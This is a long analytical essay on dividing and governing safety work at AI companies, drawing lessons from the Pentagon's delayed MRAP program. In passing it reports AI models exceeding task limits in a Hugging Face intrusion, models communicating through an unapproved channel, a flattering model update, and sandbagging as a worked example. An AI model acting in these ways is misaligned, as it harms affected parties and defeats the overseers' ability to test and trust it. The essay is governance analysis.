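In 2011 the Pentagon's MRAP office estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives. About 6,000 American service members had died in the two wars by then, so if that figure were right, almost eight times as many would have died without MRAPs. The office based its estimate on the number of attacks and troops in each vehicle, but kept the details secret. Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst, told Vanden Brook that the figure seemed high, but that saving even 3,000 lives would make the program worthwhile.

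The next year a defense official admitted that the estimate was too high. USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* gave the new figure as more than 2,000 lives saved in Afghanistan. Gates replied that nobody could determine the number but that it was certainly in the thousands.

The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) doubted that MRAPs saved many lives. Their paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, used monthly records from about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one war. The military didn't let them name the vehicles, but the three types they compared, from lightest to heaviest, cost about $50,000, $170,000 and $600,000, and the heaviest corresponds to the MRAP. Replacing the lightest type with the middle one saved lives in infantry units at a reasonable cost, but going from the middle type to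 the heaviest did not noticeably reduce deaths.

This and Lamb's figures can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Lamb reports that by 2008 the casualty rate was 6% for troops in MRAPs and 22% for those in armored Humvees. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), Rohlfs and Sullivan agreed that a soldier hit by a roadside bomb is safer in an MRAP, but they objected to assuming that everyone would behave as before.

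Suppose bombs kill ten soldiers a month in Humvees and would kill only two in MRAPs. Based on deaths per attack, MRAPs would save eight lives a month. But if insurgents then redirected half their attacks to soldiers on foot, one soldier a month might die in an MRAP and four on foot, so MRAPs would save only five lives. Rohlfs and Sullivan had no direct proof that insurgents redirected their attacks, but they found strong evidence that armored and cavalry units with MRAPs made less use of tanks and other vehicles with more firepower.

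Lamb objected that this kind of analysis ignores the wounded. The economists did measure injuries, but their cost per life saved counts only deaths. They had judged a vehicle worth buying if it cost no more than $7.5 million per life saved. Even if O'Hanlon's figure of 3,000 lives is right, a $45 billion program would have cost $15 million per life, twice that limit, so the case for the MRAP program depends on how much the prevented injuries are worth.

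The delay also affects the calculation, because large numbers of MRAPs reached the Army after casualties had begun to fall. Rohlfs and Sullivan found tentative evidence that MRAPs would have been worth their cost during heavier fighting. If so, the Pentagon bought most of them after the period when they would have helped troops most.

### Too many offices for urgent needs

The Pentagon began setting up special offices for urgent needs before Gates arrived. In 2004 it created a cell to speed up purchases that commanders considered critical. In January 2006 its task force on roadside bombs became a permanent body, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO. Between 2006 and April 2010, Congress provided nearly $16 billion to counter these bombs, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010).

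JIEDDO was responsible for countering roadside bombs and had plenty of money, but other offices kept working on the problem too. In its 2011 review of urgent needs, GAO counted dozens of offices, many with overlapping roles. At a U.S. House hearing that year, a member noted that five had a role in countering roadside bombs, eight in surveillance, and six in communications and computing. GAO told Congress that the department had no comprehensive way to manage this work and had not evaluated which offices it could combine.

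The overlap may have been worth the money wasted on a second office working on bombs, since people can die when no office does that work. But a commander with an urgent request now had to work out which office should receive it, and each office could reasonably assume that another was already handling the problem. Adding offices can therefore leave a problem neglected, as it was before the first office took it on.

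Gates wanted the special efforts to end eventually. In June 2010 he said some were ready to return to the offices that would normally handle them. He also admitted he had not found a way to get urgent action on problems that involved the whole department.

The Marine Corps tried a simpler fix. Its 2008 rules require Combat Development Command to send every urgent request to the senior council for a decision. The council can still reject a request, but requests should no longer get lost because everyone assumes someone else is handling them.

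### Two redesigns

The Pentagon created the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 to find new uses for weapons it already had. The office's best-known project adapted the SM-6, a Navy air defense missile, to also hit ships. The Army had done something similar in 2006, when Task Force ODIN put advanced sensors on turboprop planes to help counter roadside bombs.

Adapting existing equipment avoids much of the "valley of death" between research and procurement. The SM-6, for example, already had a manufacturer, a budget and a service that wanted it. But this approach can only improve on what earlier research produced, so an office that looks for quick new uses of today's missiles won't replace one that studies the physics behind a different kind of weapon.

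The second, much larger redesign came in February 2018, when the Pentagon, on orders from Congress, split the office in charge of both technology and purchasing. One half took research and engineering, and the other took acquisition and sustainment, meaning buying equipment and keeping it working. Congress wanted each half to develop its own culture and expected the research half to take risks and have "the latitude to fail". Advocates of structural ambidexterity recommend much the same thing, but they also want strong links between the halves.

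GAO's 2026 review found that the research office had many duties but little power over the Army, Navy and Air Force, which control most of the money for turning technology into equipment. Congress weakened the office further in the 2020 defense law by removing the office's authority to supervise how research money was allocated. Its officials said they usually had less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets, and saw only the main totals. They estimated that their data covered 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects. When they wanted a service to adopt something, they had to rely on persuasion.

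The services disagreed with parts of this account. Air Force officials said that they sent plenty of data and that the research office lacked the staff to analyze it.

The research office's prototype programs had better results. In fiscal year 2023, 42 of their 50 projects moved into a program run by one of the services, as did 11 of the 14 with known results in 2024. But a project counts as a success once it makes that move, so the figures don't show how many prototypes reached troops.

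The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve shows how easily such links can break. The research office started the program in 2021 to test technology that several services could use together. Army officials at first considered the funding "free money," but in 2024 they learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research funds by the same amount. Navy officials complained that some chosen projects didn't match the Navy's priorities. In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling the program, and an official told GAO that senior leaders no longer considered it a priority.

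In February 2026 GAO recommended that Congress consider letting the research office certify the services' budgets, a power that other defense offices already have over spending on cybersecurity and testing. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's three other recommendations, including one for clearer guidance on how much each service should invest in critical technologies.

The review shows that a separate research office can have a broad mandate and senior leadership and still be unable to get its work adopted, because the services decide what to buy. It doesn't show that the split caused these problems. The valley of death existed before 2018, and GAO did not compare results before and after the split.

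### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

An AI company could avoid most of the budget delay. Its executives can move researchers to a new problem within a week and ship a safeguard within months. The safeguard's users usually work for the same company, so nobody has to persuade a separate armed service to buy it. A good method can still go unused, but more likely because engineers are busy with a launch than because the next budget is two years away.

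Slow budgets explain less of the MRAP delay. Hejlik used a process meant for urgent needs, and suppliers were available before he signed the request. The request failed because two commands were waiting for each other and no rule forced anyone to decide. That could also happen in a company where people exchange messages in seconds. OpenAI staff saw models communicating through an unapproved channel in May 2026, but in July the leaders of the response still didn't know how significant this was.

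A chief executive can do what Gates did, and much faster, by making one problem the top priority and assigning people from every team to it. But executives can't act on a neglected risk until they hear about it, and Gates heard about MRAPs by chance, more than a year after the request had stalled.

The balance of power also differs, because contractors and members of Congress backed the Pentagon's future weapons, while an AI company's customers and revenue come from its current products. So the MRAP case is poor evidence that a long-term safety team would deprive product safety of resources. A company could still create a small version of the problem by protecting long-term work too rigidly, for instance by forbidding its alignment researchers to help when a released model starts behaving dangerously.

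Marines in Iraq could request MRAPs, and when the military didn't act on the request, members of Congress and reporters took up their case. Chatbot users can also complain about a product that harms them, but a system that doesn't exist yet has no users, so a neglected long-term risk may never come under the kind of pressure that got the MRAPs built.

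## Dividing by type of risk, or placing safety inside research

An AI company can divide its safety work by type of risk or by stage of a model's life instead of by time horizon. It can also place safety staff among the people who build the models. Most companies mix these approaches. For example, among the OpenAI groups that board member Zico Kolter listed in 2026, Preparedness handled a type of risk and the alignment team worked on training.

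### Three other ways to divide the work

Dividing teams by type of risk keeps each danger with the same people for as long as it lasts. A biologist who tests whether this year's model can help someone make a pathogen will test next year's model too, so nobody has to hand the risk over when it becomes urgent. OpenAI has advertised several such posts on its Preparedness team, including *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* and *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*.

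The weakness of dividing by type of risk is that someone has to list the dangers and may leave some out. In the biology notice, OpenAI describes Preparedness as working on threats that "could scale to an extreme level of severity". That description excludes harms that are mild for each user but affect millions of people. Dangers can also combine, as skill at hacking and disregard for a task's limits did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Specialists who measured the two separately might find each result tolerable.

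OpenAI has advertised for a "threat modeler" to cover such combinations. The threat modeler would work out how each kind of harm could happen, from misuse to loss of control, and act as a "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff. But this is a single post, and connecting teams doesn't necessarily give the person who holds it the power to stop a launch.

A company can divide safety work by stage, with different teams responsible for a model's training, testing, internal use and release. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that works on the earliest stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. The team builds tests to detect how and when unsafe behaviors and goals first emerge.

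Dividing teams by stage puts them in a sequence, as dividing them by time horizon does. Every released model passes through the same stages, so staff practice the hand-offs with each model and can learn from those that go badly. Under division by horizon, a risk may pass from a long-term team to a product team only once. The main weakness of dividing by stage is that some models skip a stage. Internal-only models, for example, skip release.

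In the remaining arrangement, safety staff join the teams that develop models and usually report to the same managers. They see problems early and can change a model's training, whereas a separate product team might only be able to filter its answers. But a model team has little reason to study a system that nobody is building yet, so long-term research needs either its own team or a manager who reserves time for it.

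### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI moved toward this last arrangement in July 2026. WIRED reporter Zeff saw a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving.

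Chen's main reason was speed. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, and Chen wrote that it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He told WIRED that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. In 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that OpenAI cut its time for safety testing from months to days, as Obsolete noted. When testing lasts only days, a finding is too late if it takes a week to get from one department to another.

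According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. Several experienced people left around the same time, including chief futurist Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). In 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary.

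The timing doesn't show why any of them left. One source told Axios that the wider wave of executive departures was an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Still, the new structure began without some of the people who best knew how the old one worked.

The July reorganization was not a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. WIRED reported the change on July 10, ten days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. The missed warnings of May and June also came under the old structure. Merging safety with research therefore didn't cause those failures, though this doesn't show that an earlier merger would have prevented them.

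### Whether Preparedness still exists

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on August 18. The Next Web added the denial to its article on the report, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) included a correction and an apology.

The accounts agree that separate senior people are responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. They also agree that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, no longer runs it. The Next Web reports that he now works on the implications of self-improving AI, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

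The accounts disagree about whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times described senior staff working within existing teams. OpenAI said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was replacing Scandinaro as head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial. An OECD record of the case treats the disbanding as fact, although the evidence does not establish it.

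It is more useful to ask whose main job is to combine the separate subjects. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the job was to "own OpenAI's preparedness strategy end-to-end", including identifying threats, building evaluations and coordinating safeguards. In August OpenAI named Jain as the person the subject leads report to. Jain is also responsible for the company's other safety work, so one person still oversees all the subjects, but has many other duties. Whether the change is a loss depends on how much of the combining Jain can delegate.

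The list of subjects may also have changed. When Altman advertised the job in December 2025, he gave user mental health and cybersecurity as examples of harm (Fortune, 2025). Mental health was not among the subjects OpenAI named in August. Another team may well be responsible for it, but a subject can drop off a list like this without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### What happened after August

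OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Before the release, OpenAI said it would initially restrict the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. However, a framework can stay in use after the team that wrote it is gone. The Next Web had pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model's development earlier that month.

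Two undated OpenAI job notices, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, describe Preparedness as a working team within Safety Systems. Without dates, they don't settle the question either. If they describe the arrangement before July, Preparedness was already part of the organization that Jain took over, and the change was smaller than "disbanded" suggests.

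David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he also told NPR the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

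Robinson's experience is weak evidence about the new structure, because nearly all of Robinson's three and a half years at OpenAI came before the reorganization. But Robinson and Chen agree that the pace of launches strains safety work, and they propose nearly opposite remedies. Chen moved safety staff closer to the researchers to save time. Robinson wants AI companies to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems catch human errors. Redundancy takes time, and a second check is less useful if the same manager controls both checks.

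### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has divided its safety work roughly by time horizon, with one leader over both parts. In 2024 its safety researchers wrote that, under Anca Dragan, one team worked on safety training for the current Gemini models and another on catastrophic risks from more capable systems. The second team also tested existing models for dangerous abilities, so its work was not purely long-term. In O'Reilly and Tushman's study of breakthrough projects, a similar structure of separate units under shared senior leadership did best.

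Anthropic has divided its work mainly by subject. In 2025 its research teams covered alignment, interpretability, the effects of AI on society, and "frontier red teaming", which examined what models could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A separate Safeguards team dealt with misuse of released products. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published that May, similarly had separate sections on safeguards, alignment and catastrophic abilities.

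Both descriptions are more than a year old, and the companies may have reorganized since. Public sources such as team pages and system cards describe what staff study and what their tests found, but they contain little about what matters most here, which is how much computing power each team gets and who can hold back a model.

### Where assessors sit and whom they answer to

One argument for merging safety with research is that, as The Next Web put it, a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. The flattering GPT-4o update only partly supports this argument. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance never reached the release process, but the company also overruled expert testers who were already part of that process.

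A merged organization can also move people quickly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. An executive in charge of both research and safety can order this without negotiating between departments. But the same executive can move people away from safety work when a launch is late. The pause also followed a serious public failure, which might have forced a pause under almost any structure.

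One objection to merging is that nobody may have an overall view of the risks. OpenAI says Jain does. Defenders of the change can add that OpenAI still had its Preparedness team in May and June, when it failed to connect the warnings before the intrusion.

Critics also object that assessors now report to people who want to ship models. Glaese is responsible for making models both more capable and safer, and capability is much easier to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus problem applies to the job. One reply is that Glaese came to the job as head of alignment, and that the old Preparedness team could only make recommendations anyway. That is a fair reply about formal power, but a separate team that disagrees with a launch has to raise its objection with someone outside the team, which tends to leave a record. In a merged team, an assessor and a manager can settle the disagreement before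 anyone writes it down.

Much of the argument for merging is about where safety staff work, while this last objection is about who manages them, and a company can decide the two separately. Suppose an assessor who works beside the engineers notices 80% of serious problems, but gets the launch changed in 60% of those cases because the objection goes to a manager who wants to ship. An assessor in a separate department notices 55% of serious problems, but gets the launch changed in 90% of those cases.

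| Assessor works | Assessor answers to | Notices | Gets the launch changed | Problems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the engineers | The manager of the launch | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| In a separate department | Someone outside the launch | 55% | 90% | about 50% |
| Beside the engineers | Someone outside the launch | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The numbers are invented, and the estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic, because engineers may be less open with a colleague who reports on them to somebody else. Even if the assessor noticed only 65% of problems instead of 80%, the arrangement would stop about 59%, more than either of the other two. OpenAI's July change both brought the work closer together and moved the reporting line, so it could have the drawback of the second as well as the benefit of the first.

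### Five risks under four arrangements

The table applies each arrangement in its pure form to five risks. The entries are judgments about who would probably own each risk and where it could be overlooked. A real company would combine the arrangements.

| Risk | By horizon | By type of risk | By stage of a model's life | Inside model development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Current-model team, but the research may sit with the long-term team | Often nobody, because it is too mild for a list of extreme threats | Release testers, if somebody has built a test | Model trainers, who can fix it but may be chasing user approval |
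| Biological misuse | Changes hands as models become more capable | Biology lead throughout | Testers measure it, and release staff block it | Model trainers, who may lack a biologist |
| Misbehavior by internal-only models | Unclear, because the model exists but isn't a product | Loss-of-control lead, unless it looks like a security problem | Internal-use team, if the company has one | The people running the model, who see it first but don't want to stop |
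| AI that improves AI | Long-term team, until the risk suddenly becomes current | Self-improvement lead | Hard to place, because one model helps build the next | Researchers whose own work it speeds up |
| Slow erosion of human judgment | Current by technology, distant by harm | Nobody, unless it is on the list | After release, often when a newer model has replaced the old one | Nobody, because no single model causes it |

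A company handles biological misuse best when it divides safety work by type of risk, because the problem requires rare expertise and changes little from one model to the next. That arrangement works worst for flattery, which companies handle better when they place someone close to training or release.

AI that improves AI is the hardest case for a merged organization. A research department has no use for a model that can design a pathogen, so its managers lose little by restricting that ability. But they badly want a model that speeds up AI research for their own work. An executive who sets the research goals and also supervises the people who assess this risk has a stronger conflict of interest here than on any other subject in the table. OpenAI says it has a dedicated lead for self-improvement, which ensures that somebody studies the problem but doesn't remove the conflict.

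The easiest of these gaps to notice is a subject missing from a published list, such as user mental health, because anyone can read the list and ask about the omission. Gaps between stages are also fairly easy to notice if staff check every model at each stage, including models that will never be released. A gap between time horizons can stay hidden for years, because nobody expects the product team to test for a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

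Gaps in a merged organization are probably the hardest to see from outside, because safety staff work on every model and so every risk seems to be covered.

All four arrangements in the table handle the slow erosion of human judgment badly. They organize work around models or around dangers that specialists can test for in a model, but this harm develops in people, over years and across many models. To detect it, a company would have to track how well the same users reason without help over a long time. No team would have a reason to start such a study unless somebody assigned it.

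## Naming risk owners and protecting long-term budgets

However a company divides its safety work, some risks will have to pass from one team to another. The company can name who hands over each risk and who receives it, give people jobs that span the boundary, and set up bodies that review the result. These measures mostly address coverage gaps. To keep long-term work from being crowded out, the company needs a budget that executives can't quietly spend on something else.

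### A risk register with hand-offs

An ordinary risk register lists risks and the person currently responsible for each. To cover risks that move from one team's time horizon to another's, each entry also needs the name of the next owner and a trigger, which is an observation or date that obliges the current owner to pass the risk on.

The table is a complete entry for an invented company. The risk is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it could and so looks less dangerous than it is.

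| | First model generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Only models that researchers trained to sandbag do it | A new model does it in tests without such training | Customers are using a model that may do it |
| Owner | Head of alignment research | Head of model testing | Head of product monitoring |
| Duty | Build a test that detects it | Run the test on every new model, including internal-only ones | Look for abilities that the tests missed |
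| Authority | Can run the test on any model in training | Can stop a model's release or internal use for two weeks | Can restrict a product the same day |
| Resources | Three researchers and 1% of research computing power | Four engineers and guaranteed testing time | Two analysts with access to usage records |
| Trigger for hand-off | One case in 300 tests, or the owner can't rule it out | The company releases the model | Monitoring finds a case that the test missed |
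| Next owner | Head of model testing | Head of product monitoring | Head of alignment research, to build a better test |

A real entry would give people's names as well as their titles. The current owner would stay responsible until the next one accepts in writing, and the matter would go to the chief executive if nobody accepts within five working days. The Marine Corps had no such rule in 2005, when two commands each waited for the other to act on the request for mine-resistant vehicles. If an owner leaves the company, their manager should take over the entry that day.

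If a model sandbags 1% of the time, 100 independent tests have about a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 tests have about a 5% chance. A team can therefore avoid the hand-off by testing less if the only trigger is observing sandbagging.

Triggers can also work by the calendar. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The proposal is for a government-run project, but a company could use the same triggers. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require stopping work, which would give the next owner time to prepare.

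OpenAI already has part of such a system. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates "Tracked Categories" of risk, which the company tests for before major releases, from "Research Categories", which it is still learning to assess. Sandbagging is a Research Category. A risk becomes a Tracked Category if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. But OpenAI reviews the Research Categories only "periodically", and a serious risk that nobody can yet measure could stay there indefinitely.

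In August 2026 OpenAI used a more cautious trigger. It tightened security around the development of its unreleased Astra model because the model did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

A register is also useful when a company stops tracking a risk. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. A critical review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that society could not cope with an extremely persuasive model, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. A year later, "harmful manipulation" was one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply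 with new laws. OpenAI said it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. Its staff may have worked on persuasion throughout, but a register entry would have recorded who took it over in 2025 and what would make the company track it again.

A risk register lists only the risks people have thought of. Someone has to be responsible for adding new ones, including harms that fit no team's mandate, such as the slow erosion of human judgment.

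### How much a name achieves

Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, tried to work out how owners, triggers and authority each affect coverage. Iyer modeled three kinds of software team, from a conventional one to one that runs AI agents, and scored how each would handle a set of failures. For each failure, a team got 0 to 2 points each for detecting it, containing it and getting it to an accountable person, and a total of two or less counted as low coverage.

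The team running agents had low coverage of five failures, and the other two teams had none. Iyer then gave that team owners for three neglected areas: the rules for the agents' tools, the agents' chains of actions, and the boundary with other teams. Coverage of all five failures rose out of the low band without any new alarms or powers.

Iyer wrote these synthetic scenarios and a program scored them, so the result doesn't show that naming owners prevented anything at a real company. Three engineering managers recognized nearly all the scenarios as things they had seen or could imagine, which supports the choice of scenarios but doesn't show that naming owners works.

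The scoring also guarantees much of the measured benefit of naming an owner, because a clear owner automatically earns two points. In one of Iyer's examples, a model's answers become more variable and another team's software starts to fail. Nobody detects the cause (0 points), someone can eventually undo the change (1), and nobody owns the problem (0). Naming an owner would raise the total from 1 to 3, which counts as medium coverage, even though the owner would still have no alarm for the problem.

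Iyer proposes giving each area a detection trigger and the power to contain damage as well as a named owner, which is a good minimum for a register. For the boundary between teams, Iyer suggests an owner named jointly by both sides. If that means two people, each may assume the other is watching, so it is safer to choose one person and require them to consult the other team.

A named owner may also lack authority, as OpenAI's Preparedness team did in 2023. In the hypothetical register entry, the head of model testing can stop a release for two weeks without asking anyone. Executives could overrule the decision, but only in writing, and they would then own the risk. The power has a time limit because owners will sometimes stop a launch unnecessarily. An owner who needs permission for every step is an adviser, and the register should instead list the person who gives permission.

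### Liaisons and rotation

A liaison belongs to one team but spends part of the week with another and attends both teams' planning meetings. Liaisons help with problems too vague to set off a trigger, such as a tester's feeling that a model has become oddly agreeable. In the survey by Jansen and colleagues, firms with more such links between departments were better at combining old and new work.

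Companies often describe the link between teams without saying who provides it. In a statement for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the teams monitoring its products "feed the learnings back to the upstream safety teams." Appointing a liaison would make this somebody's job. But if the liaison becomes the only connection between the teams, that connection breaks when the person leaves or gets too busy. Liaisons also usually lack the authority to act on what they learn, so they should be able to open a register entry that an owner has to answer.

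Under staff rotation, people work in another team for several months, then return knowing what that team's tests miss and whom to call. Rotation reduces coverage gaps, but it can make crowding out worse. If a long-term team has twelve researchers and each spends six months out of every three years with the release team, two are away on average. If launches routinely keep them three months longer, the average rises to three, a quarter of the team.

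A company can discourage its release team from keeping borrowed researchers too long by making rotation an exchange. For every researcher who joins the release team, a release engineer joins the research team, and both return on the same date. If the release team keeps the researcher longer, it also has to work without its engineer for longer.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

A review committee brings together people from several specialties to judge one model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate.

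The 2025 framework lets the group settle some questions and only advise on others.

| Question | The group's role | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model, if that is unclear? | Decides | The group |
| How could this kind of model cause severe harm? | Reviews and approves the analysis | The group |
| Has the model reached a dangerous level of ability? | Determines this, or asks for more tests | The group, though leadership decides what to do about it |
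| Are the safeguards good enough? | Assesses them and makes a recommendation | Chief executive or delegate |
| Should OpenAI release the model? | Recommends | Chief executive or delegate, whom the board can reverse |
| What should OpenAI invest in for later models? | Recommends | Chief executive or delegate |

OpenAI's leaders can act without the group, as they could under the 2023 version. They also control the money for safeguards. The group can formally raise long-term needs with the chief executive through its recommendations on later models, but those recommendations don't come with a budget.

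OpenAI's rules partly address the common objection that committees spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and a single executive decides on the release. A rotating chair may have moved on by the time a decision turns out badly, but OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. A bigger weakness is that members depend on the executive they advise, so a member who often objects to launches might not get another term.

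The board's Safety and Security Committee is one level up and further from the schedule. Fortune (2025) reported that it has four members and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said it considers the whole range of safety issues, including harm to users' mental health, not just catastrophes. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the committee, added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) doubt that the committee's approval power is real. A record of releases it delayed or changed would help answer them.

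The advisory group mainly addresses coverage gaps, since specialists from several teams look at the same evidence, but it can do this only for cases that reach it. The framework covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Even so, the group could not act on the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion unless someone recognized them and passed them on.

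### Three lines of defense

The three lines of defense model, long familiar in banking, separates people who take risks from people who check them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed it for AI companies. Applied there, it works roughly as follows:

- **First line:** the researchers and product teams who build and run models own the risks they create.
- **Second line:** risk, safety and compliance staff set standards, advise the first line and monitor how it manages its risks.
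- **Third line:** internal auditors check whether the other two lines work and report to the board rather than to the executives.

The model makes gaps easier to see. A safety team that builds a safeguard and also judges whether it is good enough works in both the first and second lines, so somebody else should check that judgment. OpenAI made its second line less independent when it merged safety with research in July 2026.

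The model is hard to apply to long-term risks because no product team is building the system that might cause them, so no one fills the first line. A company could make its head of research the owner of risks from future systems and let the long-term team do the work. Otherwise the long-term team may find a danger that no one is obliged to act on.

Internal auditors' job is to find out whether the company's arrangements exist in practice, not to discover new dangers in models. For example, an auditor could pick register entries at random, ask each owner what would make them hand the risk over, and check whether they have the staff listed. If a tenth of 200 entries had no working owner, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about nine times in ten.

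Schuett acknowledges that internal audit is expensive, slows work down and has little empirical support. Internal audit also depends on auditors who understand AI and are willing to report bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends both internal auditors and a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risk. Audits of how AI companies organize their safety work are still uncommon, so there is little experience to show whether either would help.

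### What the law requires in 2026

The European Union and California both expect companies to organize responsibility for the most serious risks, but neither requires them to publish a named owner for each risk.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. METR's (2025) template for companies divides the code's commitment on responsibility into three parts: defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Companies that follow the code assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, a division that closely resembles the three lines of defense. The resources listed in the code include staff, money and computing power.

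The code also offers a more specific arrangement for showing that a company has met the duty on responsibilities. It bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from also running research or product development. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could not fill that role, but another executive could, and the company may be able to meet the duty in another way.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law lets each company design those practices.

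SB 53 and the EU's rules treat internal-only models differently. SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Companies must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. The EU's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the market. They can apply while the company is still developing such a model, but they probably don't cover a research model that it never intends to offer to anyone.

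The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 shows how a company can respond to these rules without naming risk owners. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail, the framework refers readers to the part of the Preparedness Framework that sets up the Safety Advisory Group. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where they might circumvent oversight.

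The laws have still widened what OpenAI formally tracks. The governance framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the first document but not the second. (OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.)

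Written procedures can fail, though. In the same document, OpenAI described an incident response plan for rating the severity of AI incidents and notifying the right teams, but over the next six weeks, warnings about misbehaving models didn't reach the people who needed them.

### A pledge of computing power that outsiders can check

None of this stops executives from giving a long-term team's chips to a product launch. Ring-fencing those chips can, but only if people can tell whether the team is getting them. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge to its Superalignment team left that unclear.

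Suppose a company promises at least 8% of its computing power for research on systems beyond its next two releases. A checkable version would settle these terms in advance:

| Term | What the pledge specifies |
|---|---|
| Denominator | All computing used for research and training that quarter, on owned and rented chips |
| What counts | Projects on a list approved by a board committee, excluding tests for upcoming releases |
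| Period | Every quarter for four years, with no saving most of it for the end |
| Quality | Chips as good as those for the main training runs, at times when researchers can use them |
| Who counts | Internal auditors or an outside firm, using the records of which jobs ran on which chips |
| What the company publishes | The share delivered, and the shares requested and refused, within 60 days |
| Exceptions | Only the board committee can approve one, in writing, with a date for repayment |

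Each definition can change the answer. Suppose the company uses 1,000 units of computing for research and training in a quarter and another 2,000 to run its products. The long-term projects get 45 units, and tests for the next release get 40. If the tests count as long-term safety, the share is 8.5% and the company has kept its promise. Excluding the tests lowers the share to 4.5%, and including the computing for products in the total lowers it further to 1.5%. An outsider who sees only the company's percentage can't tell which calculation it used.

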